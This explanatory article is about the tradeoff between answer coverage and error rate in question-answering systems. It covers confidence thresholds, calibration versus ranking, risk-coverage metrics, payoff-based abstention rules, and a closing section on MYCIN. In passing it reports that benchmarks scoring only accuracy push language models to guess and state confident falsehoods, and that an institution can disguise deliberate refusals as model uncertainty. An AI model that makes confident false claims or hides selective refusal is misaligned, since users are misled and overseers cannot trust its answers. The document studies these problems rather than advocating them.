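# The tradeoff between answer coverage and error rate in question-answering systems

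## What are coverage and risk, and how is one traded for the other?

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Examples include hand-built expert systems, machines that play quiz shows, tools that answer only from a fixed set of documents, and the language models behind current chatbots. Some of these programs answer every question, while others can *abstain*, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". (Chatbots also refuse questions for policy or safety reasons, which is a separate matter.) Abstaining helps when the answer would have been wrong and hurts when it would have been right. No system separates the two cases perfectly, so reducing errors usually means giving fewer right answers too, and how many are lost varies a great deal from system to system.

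In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow studied the tradeoff in machines that read print. Poor printing and noise in the device make some characters hard to recognize, and a machine that can reject doubtful characters makes fewer errors. One of Chow's aims was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a general relation between the two rates. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) introduced the current term, "risk–coverage trade-off", and defined risk and coverage for any classifier that can reject inputs.

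### Ten questions and three thresholds

A common design produces an answer first and then decides whether to release it. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) describes a version in which the system gives every answer a *confidence score*, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The developer sets a *threshold*, and the system shows the user the answer if its score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. This design is called *selective answering*. Developers can instead train a model to write "I don't know" itself. There may then be no visible score, but the same counts describe the result.

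Suppose that out of N questions the system answers C correctly and E wrongly, and abstains on the rest. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this notation for the two basic quantities, and a third follows from them:

- *Coverage* is (C + E) / N, the share of all questions that the system answers.
- *Risk* is E / (C + E), the share of the answers given that are wrong. One minus risk is the *precision*.
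- *Wrong-answer share* is E / N, wrong answers as a share of everything asked. It equals risk times coverage.

Risk and wrong-answer share are easy to confuse because both count the same errors, but risk divides them by the number of questions answered, while wrong-answer share divides them by the number asked. Someone who has received an answer wants to know the risk, because the unanswered questions are irrelevant to whether that answer is right. Someone who runs the service and has to deal with complaints may care more about the wrong-answer share. A system that never answers has a wrong-answer share of zero, but its risk is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

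Here are ten invented questions, sorted by the system's confidence. In each row, the last three columns give the result of answering that question and all those above it.

| Place | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.93 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.88 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.81 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
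| 5 | 0.74 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.66 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.52 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.41 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.15 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.90, the system answers two questions and gets both right. At 0.60 it answers six, one of them wrongly, so the risk is one in six, or 17%. At 0.20 it answers nine, three of them wrongly, so the risk is 33%. Each pair of coverage and risk is an *operating point*, and the *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

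The curve need not rise smoothly. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.85 halves the coverage, from 60% to 30%, and doubles the risk, because the wrong answer in third place is now one of three answers instead of one of six. Cattelan and Silva (2023) note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that rejecting more cases usually lowers the risk, but not always. Raising the threshold never increases the wrong-answer share, however, because it never adds an error. With thousands of questions the curve is smoother, except at its far left end, where the system gives only a few answers and one confident mistake changes the risk considerably.

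### Reasons for silence

There is more than one good reason for a system to abstain. Consider a system built to answer questions about encyclopedia articles. If a user asks what Napoleon dreamed on the night before Waterloo, that is an *unanswerable question*, because nobody can answer it from what is known. A question about this morning's court ruling is an *out-of-domain question*. It falls outside the material the developers had in mind, though it has an answer and the system might get it right. A third user asks for the length of a river that has its own article, and the system picks the wrong number from the text. This question is answerable and in the domain, so the only reason to abstain is that this particular system would get it wrong.

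Kamath and colleagues distinguish these cases and base abstention only on the last one, so a system should abstain when it would answer incorrectly if forced to answer. They reject abstaining on all out-of-domain questions as too conservative, because question-answering models often get a fair fraction of them right. Unanswerable questions are different because no system or person could do better from the same information. A stronger system should therefore answer more out-of-domain and hard questions, but no more unanswerable ones.

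For questions that have no answer, the ideal coverage is zero. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that a group can run on its own computers, reports coverage separately for questions about fabricated references and missing sources, and three language models came close to zero on them. The risk on these questions was calculated from only three to seven answers per test condition, which is too few to interpret. If a test mixes these questions with answerable ones, a coverage of 80% could mean that the system answers too rarely or too often, depending on how many of the questions have answers.

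### The two limiting curves

How much a system can gain by abstaining depends on its *ranking ability*, or how well its confidence scores place right answers above wrong ones. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the overview of IBM's quiz machine, plots the two extreme cases for a system that gets 40% of questions right when it answers all of them.

In the bad case, the scores carry no information about which answers are correct. The released answers are in effect a random sample of all the answers, so 60% of them are wrong at any threshold. Abstaining lowers the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, because the system answers fewer questions, but the answers it does give are no more likely to be correct.

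In the best case, every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one. Let a be the accuracy at full coverage and c the coverage. As long as c is no larger than a, the system gives only right answers and the risk is zero. When c is larger than a, the system answers aN of N questions correctly and (c − a)N incorrectly, so the risk is (c − a)/c, or 1 − a/c. For example, if a is 40% and the system answers half the questions, the risk is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 20%. Its precision is then 80%, compared with 40% when it answers every question.

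| Coverage | Risk with no ranking ability | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

Real systems fall between uninformative and perfect ranking. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that got 49.6% of questions right when it answered all of them. At 50% coverage, uninformative confidence scores would have left its precision at 49.6%, and perfect ranking would have raised it to 99.2%. Combining three confidence scores raised precision to 67.4%, a little over a third of the possible gain.

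A better confidence score can close only part of the gap between a system's actual curve and the perfect one, which is computed in hindsight. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this gap and split it into its causes. One cause is poor ranking. Another is noise in the cases themselves. When the right answer is close to a coin toss given the information available, no score can predict which answers will be wrong. A weak underlying model, chance variation in a small test, and a change in the kind of input also widen the gap.

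The formula also limits what filtering can do, since withholding answers never creates a right one. *MuninAI* reports a case that exceeds this limit. On answerable questions about scientific literature, the open model gpt-oss-20b had a coverage of 84% and a risk of 52% when it worked alone. Inside the assistant's software, its coverage was 63% and its risk 10%. Right answers rose from 41% of all questions to 56%, which filtering alone could not have achieved. Even a perfect filter on the model's original answers would have left a risk of about 35% at the lower coverage. So the software improved the answers as well as making the model more cautious, and the whole curve moved. Nearly every comparison of two systems raises the question of whether a change moves a system along its curve or moves the curve itself.

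### Calibration is not ranking ability

A confidence score can be good in two largely independent ways. It has good *calibration* if the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so seven in ten answers with a confidence of 70% should be right. It has good *ranking ability* if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, which depends only on the order of the scores.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) separates the two with a pair of imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time and gives correct predictions a confidence of 0.6 and incorrect ones 0.4.

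The 95% model is perfectly calibrated. The 40% model is badly calibrated, because its predictions at 0.6 are always right and its predictions at 0.4 are always wrong. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. It is 0 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. But an investor who ignores every prediction below 0.5 can use the 40% model and never lose money on a wrong forecast. With the 95% model, one prediction in twenty is wrong, and the investor can't tell which.

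The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a standard measure of ranking ability. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no ranking ability and 1 means a perfect ranking. The 95% model has an AUROC of 0.5 and the 40% model has 1. The ten-question table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79.

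Repairing calibration may therefore do nothing for the tradeoff. If a developer halves all ten scores in the table and also halves the threshold, the system releases the same answers. Rabanser and Papernot prove that any correction that keeps the scores in order leaves the tradeoff unchanged. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, is a partial exception. It divides a model's raw scores for all its options by one constant before turning them into probabilities, which can slightly change how answers rank by confidence. Galil and colleagues found that it mostly improved ranking in the image classifiers they examined, whereas Rabanser and Papernot found that it improved calibration but left the distance to the perfect curve largely unchanged.

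The small model in *One Model, Two Precisions* had well-calibrated confidence scores, but they were only middling at ranking right answers above wrong ones. After correction, its expected calibration error was between 0.014 and 0.032, which is close to perfect. On average, answers scored at 60% were right about 60% of the time. Yet when the model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, about a third of its answers were still wrong.

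Calibration still matters. A user who sees "70% sure" needs answers with that score to be right about 70% of the time, and so does anyone who wants to set a threshold in advance based on how harmful an error would be. Poor calibration can also spoil the ranking of answers. Kamath and colleagues describe a case where scores are too high on one kind of question and accurate on another, so wrong answers to the first kind rank above right answers to the second.

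### Why a single score misleads

Developers usually report a single metric, and each of the common metrics implicitly assigns a score to abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss these metrics in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. Accuracy over all questions gives no credit for either an abstention or a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers, which they call the hallucination rate, counts an abstention the same as a right answer. Accuracy minus the share of wrong answers scores an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one.

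Their example has two models. One answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly. The other answers 80% of questions, 90% of them correctly.

| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 90% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong-answer share | 0.05% | 8% |

The second model has much higher accuracy, but the first gives a smaller share of wrong answers. Neither number is enough to tell which model is better at abstaining, because the table includes only one point on each model's curve, and the two points are at different coverage levels. If its developers let the second model answer only the 5% of questions it is most confident about, it might also be right 99% of the time. It could then do everything the first model does and much more, but the table doesn't show whether this is the case.

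Precision alone is not enough, because it ignores the value lost when a system abstains. The share of all questions answered wrongly is also easy to lower without any skill. Withholding half the answers at random halves that share on average, but each remaining answer is as likely to be wrong as before.

A model's coverage can closely match the share of questions it can answer even if it often misjudges which ones those are. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a mathematics problem or pass it to a stronger system. One model chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% of its decisions would have been correct.

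### Measures that use the curve

Zhang and colleagues address this problem by comparing systems at *matched coverage*. If one system answers 60% of the questions and offers no way to change that, they adjust the other's threshold until it also answers 60%, and then compare the two risks. This works for a model with built-in abstention, which has only one operating point, as long as the other system has an adjustable threshold. It is the fairest simple comparison, but the result holds only at the matched coverage.

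Another measure is *coverage at a fixed accuracy*, the share of questions a system can answer if, say, 80% of its answers must be right. Kamath and colleagues tested a reading model on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar material, using the model's own probability for its answer as the confidence score. It could answer 48% of the questions at 80% precision and 21% at 90%. If the confidence scores had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 75% and 67%. (By the limiting formula, the best possible coverage at precision p is a/p, so the model must have been right on about 60% of the questions overall.) Raising the required precision from 80% to 90% therefore reduces coverage by 27 percentage points for the real system, compared with 8 for a perfect ranker. This measure suits anyone who already knows how much error is tolerable.

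A researcher with no particular use in mind may want to judge the whole curve. The usual measure is the *area under the risk–coverage curve*, for which lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines it for a finite test as the mean of the risk after the most confident answer, after the two most confident, and so on through all the answers. For the ten questions above, this mean is 0.22. Perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.11. Random order would give 0.40 on average, because the expected risk at every coverage is then the overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes for its own baseline.

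The area under the curve depends on both how often the system is right and how well it ranks its answers. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, tried to isolate the ranking by subtracting the area under the perfect curve, which is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) for an error rate r at full coverage. Galil and colleagues found that the difference still depends on accuracy. Their two stock-market models show that the plain area can be a poor guide to what a user needs. The 40% model has an area of about 0.23 by the formula above, against 0.05 for the 95% model, although only the 40% model can offer error-free predictions.

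The same thing happens with real models. Galil and colleagues compared 523 image classifiers and found that EfficientNet-V2-XL had better overall accuracy and a better area under the curve than ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% precision at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% at every coverage below half. Cattelan and Silva point out that when two systems' curves cross, as these do, the better system depends on the operating point, and the area does not show which system is better at a given point.

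*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that an error high in the order counts again in the risk at every later coverage. It counts most at the start, where there are few other answers to dilute it. In a test of ten questions, a wrong answer in first place adds 0.29 to the area and a wrong answer in last place adds 0.01. If the wrong answer in third place in the table above had come first, the area would have risen from 0.22 to 0.37, almost the level of random order, even though 17 of the 24 pairs would still be in the right order.

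As a result, the area can improve when a system gets worse. On a standard set of small images, Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse area. A few very confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused this. The images behind such errors tended to be ambiguous or mislabelled, so the measure gave great weight to what may have been mistakes in the test.

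Their proposal is to average the wrong-answer share over all coverages in place of the risk. They call it the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC. It depends on accuracy a and ranking ability in a fixed way:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The AUGRC is half the chance that, for two questions drawn at random, the system gets both wrong, or gets only one wrong and is more confident in that one. It always improves when accuracy rises and AUROC stays the same, or when AUROC rises and accuracy stays the same. For the ten questions it is 0.13, compared with 0.08 for perfect ranking and 0.20 for random order. Moving the wrong answer from third place to first raises it only to 0.15. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six sets of images, switching between the two measures changed the top three on five of the six.

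The AUGRC fixes the erratic weighting but still averages over every threshold, including those that nobody would use. It too ranks the 95% stock-market model as better, with a score of 0.025 against 0.18 (lower is better). *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of confidence scores in the diagnosis of rare diseases, notes that the AUGRC can't provide an independent check on the AUROC when two scores rate the same answers. Accuracy is then identical for both scores, so by the formula above the two measures must rank them in the same order. In one of the study's comparisons, one score was better when measured over the whole curve, while the other was better by 8 percentage points at a particular operating point, although the test was too small to settle either difference.

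Someone choosing a system is safer relying on coverage at the required accuracy or risk at the intended coverage. The area is mainly useful to researchers comparing methods before anyone has decided what they will be used for. All these measures, however, count every wrong answer alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every coverage, and so the same area, even though the errors one of them makes confidently are much more harmful. It also constructs pairs in which the system with the better area is the worse one to use once each error is weighted by its harm.

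## When is silence better than an answer?

Whether a system should answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is better than silence exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

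If t is this break-even chance, then L = t/(1 − t), so knowing the penalty for an error is enough to set the threshold. The average gain from answering is then (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when p exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Gain if p = 60% | Gain if p = 80% | Gain if p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

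An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving when an error loses 1 point (t = 0.5) or 3 points (t = 0.75), but not when it loses 9 (t = 0.9). On the ten invented questions used earlier, a system that answers everything gets six right and four wrong, so it scores 2, −6 and −30 points at these three thresholds. If it gives only answers with confidence above t, it scores 3, 0 and 2.

The threshold t applies to each answer separately, so it is not the system's overall precision. If the probabilities are accurate and t = 0.75, every released answer has more than a 75% chance of being right, and overall precision is usually well above 75%. A system with 90% precision may still be giving a group of answers that it should withhold because they are right only 40% of the time.

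The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities. If a system assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, it will give all of them at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.2 points on each.

### When silence has a price

Silence usually has a downside, because the user has to look elsewhere or a company has to pay an employee to take over the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and silence loses c points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering is better than silence whenever p − (1 − p)L > −c. The penalty for silence therefore lowers the threshold that p must exceed from t = L/(1 + L) to t − c(1 − t).

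| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold if silence is free | If silence costs 0.5 | If silence costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 85% | 80% |

When silence carries the same penalty as an error, the system should always answer. When the penalty for errors is large, the same penalty for silence has much less effect on whether the system should answer.

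A person who is passed the question may well answer it correctly, which this calculation leaves out. If the person is right with probability h and asking them loses k points, the threshold becomes h − k(1 − t), where t is the threshold when silence scores zero. When an error loses 3 points, t is 75%. Asking a person who is right 95% of the time, at a loss of half a point, raises the threshold to 82.5%. If the person is right only 70% of the time, it drops to 57.5%.

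All of these are cases of Chow's rule, which is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a cutoff set by the penalties for wrong answers and for abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits Chow's 1970 paper with showing that this policy is optimal. Changing the penalties moves the system along its risk–coverage curve. They can also change from one question to the next. For example, IBM's quiz machine Watson changed its threshold with the state of the game.

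### Tests that make guessing the best policy

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A wrong answer then costs nothing, so t is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right beats silence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason why language models go on making confident false statements. (They also derive a lower bound on the errors that a model makes after its first stage of training, which is a separate argument.)

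OpenAI's page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for someone's birthday but doesn't have that information. A guess of September 10 has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

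Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" may get only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

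In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that tests affect models because developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models. A technique that makes a model more cautious will usually lower its accuracy score, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it. The mathematics of this incentive is beyond dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in actual models the incentive causes. Measuring that would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules.

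Results from OpenAI's models show how much an accuracy score can leave out. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, most of them hard. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the aim as getting many answers right and few wrong, and the test counts unattempted questions separately. OpenAI published the first three rows below for two of its small models, and the other rows are calculated from them.

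| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Risk | 54% | 76% |
| Points per 100 questions at t = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions at t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions at t = 0.75 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points, or one twenty-fifth of the credit for a right answer. Neither model is much use on these questions to someone who needs reliable answers, because at t = 0.5 or above, both score below a system that never answers.

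The table gives one point per model, at very different coverages, so it can't show on its own whether the newer model is better at answering correctly or only abstains more often. In a rerun reported in the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues told both models to answer everything. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so their ability to answer correctly was about equal. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions, mostly ones it would otherwise have gotten wrong. Its right answers fell by only 5.8 percentage points, to 16.0%, while its wrong answers fell by 55.9 points, to 20.8%.

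### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the scoring rule be printed in the instructions. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Examinations for people have long done something similar. India's JEE and NEET entrance examinations deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know the rule.

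Some tests of language models already penalized errors. The proposal adds that the model should be told the penalty and that well-known benchmarks should adopt it, since a separate test for false statements is easy to ignore. Telling the model matters because the best behaviour depends on the threshold t. When t is hidden, a cautious model scores best at one value and a bold model at another. A model that is told t can use the same policy at every value and answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds t, which is always the best choice.

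The 2026 article uses an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. Kalai and colleagues tested it in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When no rule was stated, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy on SimpleQA, for instance from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the rule was stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, which would give a developer a reason to adopt it.

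Part of that result comes from the design. With no penalty for errors, abstaining is pointless, and the safeguard became a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers. When an error lost 1 point, the safeguard helped whether or not the model had been told the rule. GPT-5's average score was 0.05 with neither the rule nor the safeguard, 0.18 with the rule alone, 0.28 with the safeguard alone and 0.30 with both. Penalizing errors was therefore enough to make the safeguard useful, and telling the model about the penalty added little once the safeguard was in place.

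The four models abstained more as t rose, with one exception, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Do models follow the number?

A model may abstain more when the prompt offers that option, yet not respond to the threshold t. Moon separated these two effects in November 2026, using twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions when the prompt contained only the scoring rule, and on 91% when one more line told them to reply with just an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

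The models also failed when they didn't have to estimate anything. Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them its probability of being right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, they averaged 0.037. It worked better to have an outside program compare a corrected confidence score with the threshold t. The program released 46% of the answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, with precisions of 71%, 82% and 89%, but Moon had fitted the correction to the same questions used for this test. Results varied when the correction came from a different set. With a correction fitted to trivia questions and applied to questions about more obscure subjects, the program scored lower at 0.75 than it would have by answering nothing. With a correction fitted to the obscure questions and applied to trivia, it was cautious,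 but at 0.5 it still scored higher than the models did when they decided for themselves.

Small models may be worse at this, since the larger ones in the 2026 article did respond to t. But wording matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), experimenters told models to abstain on multiple-choice questions when their confidence was below a stated threshold. With a prompt also used for GPT-4o and two other models, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The experimenters wrote 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%, where any doubt should lead a model to abstain. Developers have also tried using the penalty as a reward in training, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts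 to make one model follow any stated target had failed.

A more elaborate prompt works better than a bare instruction, but it still doesn't make a model follow the threshold. In *I-CALM* (April 2026), Zong, Li and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, gave them five principles about truthfulness and humility, and told them the scores would be +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, so the threshold t is 0.7. After each abstention, they made the model guess anyway to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

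The quality of abstention can be measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Averaged over three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on this measure than the best alternative at the same coverage. For GPT-5 mini, however, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better. The last column below applies the announced payoffs to that model's published results.

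| GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a test of obscure facts | Coverage | Risk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Stated confidence with a cutoff | 56% | 32% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
| Total silence | 0% | – | 0.40 |

GPT-5 mini's risk was 36%, but it would have been below 30% if the model had followed the payoffs with accurate probabilities. It would have scored higher by answering nothing. The plain instruction scored highest, although Zong and colleagues consider it far too cautious, and it cut Llama 3 8B's coverage to 0.2%. Their objection makes sense if lost answers matter more than the announced payoffs imply. In that case, 0.4 is too high a reward for silence, and stating it in the prompt only nudges the model toward a level of coverage that happens to be reasonable.

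Another objection is that real users almost never state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and add that a test with hidden but suitable penalties could measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, which their own test cannot. For example, inventing a capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than inventing a meaning for an acronym. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories that leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

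More accurate models and web search will not eliminate the problem, because some questions will always be unanswerable, and an accuracy score still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

### What lost answers cost

Under the decision rule, abstaining on a batch of questions is better than answering if the system would have got less than a fraction t of them right. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, abstaining lost 5.8 right answers for every 55.9 wrong ones avoided. About 9% of the withheld answers would have been right, so abstaining was the better choice for any threshold t above about 0.09.

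On easier questions, abstaining loses many more right answers for each error it avoids. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The models listed the information each question required, rated their confidence in each item and abstained if the average was below 0.9. Compared with answering everything, this reduced coverage to 87.6% and wrong answers from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, but it also reduced right answers from 86.9% to about 78.6%. The models lost two right answers for each wrong one they avoided, so the method is worthwhile only if an error does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which means a t above roughly two-thirds. Şenol compares abstention to a physician's referral to a specialist, and errors in medicine are often that harmful, but they probably aren't when someone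 is settling a bet about a film.

Both calculations leave out the user's reaction. A common commercial argument is that people would leave a chatbot that often said "I don't know" for one that always answered. This is plausible partly because users notice silence at once but may discover a wrong answer late or never. Suppose users would want a threshold of 75%, but each non-answer costs the company 1 point in lost business. The company's best threshold is then 50%, so it will give answers that are 50% to 75% likely to be right, which its users would be better off without.

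There is little evidence for the prediction that people would stop using a chatbot that often declines to answer. The experiments by Kalai, Zong, Moon and Şenol compare answers with a key and involve no users. WildBench's rubric suggests that its designers expected people to prefer a flawed answer to none, but the rubric is a judgement about helpfulness, not a record of what people did. A 52% abstention rate on SimpleQA doesn't mean that users would go without an answer half the time, because everyday questions are mostly easier. How often people would accept a refusal probably depends on whether they could have answered the question themselves and whether the chatbot offers something else, such as a place to look.

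### Who gets the silence

Average accuracy can also hide uneven effects across groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined classifiers on five collections of photographs, x-rays and text. Abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy on all five, but it tended to help most in groups where accuracy was already high. In a task that involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group of sentence pairs and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 percentage points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more.

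Classifiers often learn a shortcut that works for most cases. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who are still waiting for treatment, and it may do so with high confidence. A single confidence threshold works well only if a score of 0.9 corresponds to the same accuracy for every group. If answers with that score are right 95% of the time for one group and 60% for another, the threshold lets through many of the second group's errors.

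Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on all of them. This training requires knowing each example's group. Their classifiers were much simpler than current language models, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over. The same problem can arise in any system whose confidence is less reliable for some people's questions than for others', such as those in a language that is rare in its training data.

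An institution can also deliberately make a model abstain more often for some people than for others. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lender, for example, can pass off its unwillingness to serve certain people as the model's uncertainty. It also shows that an auditor can detect this by checking whether the model is right far more often than its stated confidence implies.

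## What did systems built before language models do at the edge of their knowledge?

Chow's rule requires the probability that an answer is right, which a working system has to estimate. Before language models, builders of question-answering systems approached this problem in different ways. For MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, doctors and programmers assigned confidence scores by hand to hundreds of rules. PRECISE, a 2003 program for questioning databases, had no confidence scores and answered only questions that fitted a formal definition. IBM trained Watson on thousands of old quiz clues to estimate its chance of being right. Published tests show how well these systems did on the questions they were built for, but contain much less about questions just outside that range.

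### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on treating infections, often before a laboratory had identified the cause. It first covered bacteria in the blood and later meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. Its medical knowledge was a set of about 500 if–then rules. One of them, Rule 036, as van Melle gives it in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, has three conditions:

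- the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test);
- it is rod-shaped;
- it is anaerobic, meaning that it grows without oxygen.

If all three hold, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a type of bacterium.

The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Facts about the patient have certainty factors too, since a doctor may be unsure of an answer. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty factor among the rule's conditions and multiplies it by the rule's factor. Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the shape is fairly clear (0.9) and the need for an oxygen-free environment is less certain (0.7). The lowest value is 0.7, so the rule supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty factor of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

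When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, their combined strength is X + Y(1 − X). A second rule with a strength of 0.3 would raise the strength of a conclusion from 0.42 to about 0.59.

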